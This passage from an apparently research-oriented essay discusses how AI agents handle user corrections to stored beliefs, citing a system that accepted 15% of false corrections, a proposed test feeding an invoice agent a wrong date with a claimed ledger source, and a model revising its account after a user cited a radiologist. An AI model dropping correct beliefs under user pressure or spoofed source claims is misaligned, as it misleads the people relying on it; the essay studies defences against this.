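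*Truth for Believable AI*, which uses tags to limit how firmly an agent may state a claim, comes closest. Its experiment compared this system with one that ignored the tags, using 60 facts and a very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The benefit of the tags fell short of the target set in advance.

The same system did better at handling corrections. It accepts a user's correction to a stored belief only if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or if a document in its store supports the correction. It accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. In the invoice example, this rule would let the agent rely on the original document for the due date, however often the employee insisted. But a user can still overwrite any belief the agent isn't confident about, even if a document contradicts the user.

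Researchers could test this directly by sending the invoice agent a message that gives the date as 31 July and names the ledger as its source. In half the cases, the software would confirm the source with a label that the message can't alter, and in the rest there would be no label. The date would be wrong in some cases, and half the agents would have to name the source of each date before answering. The labels would be judged helpful if agents rejected more wrong dates with the labels than without them and still accepted the right ones.

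Naming the source might help models less than it helped the eyewitnesses in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment, who mostly needed a reminder to think about where each memory came from. Opus 5 already mentioned the radiologist in the same sentence where it changed its description of the diaphragm.
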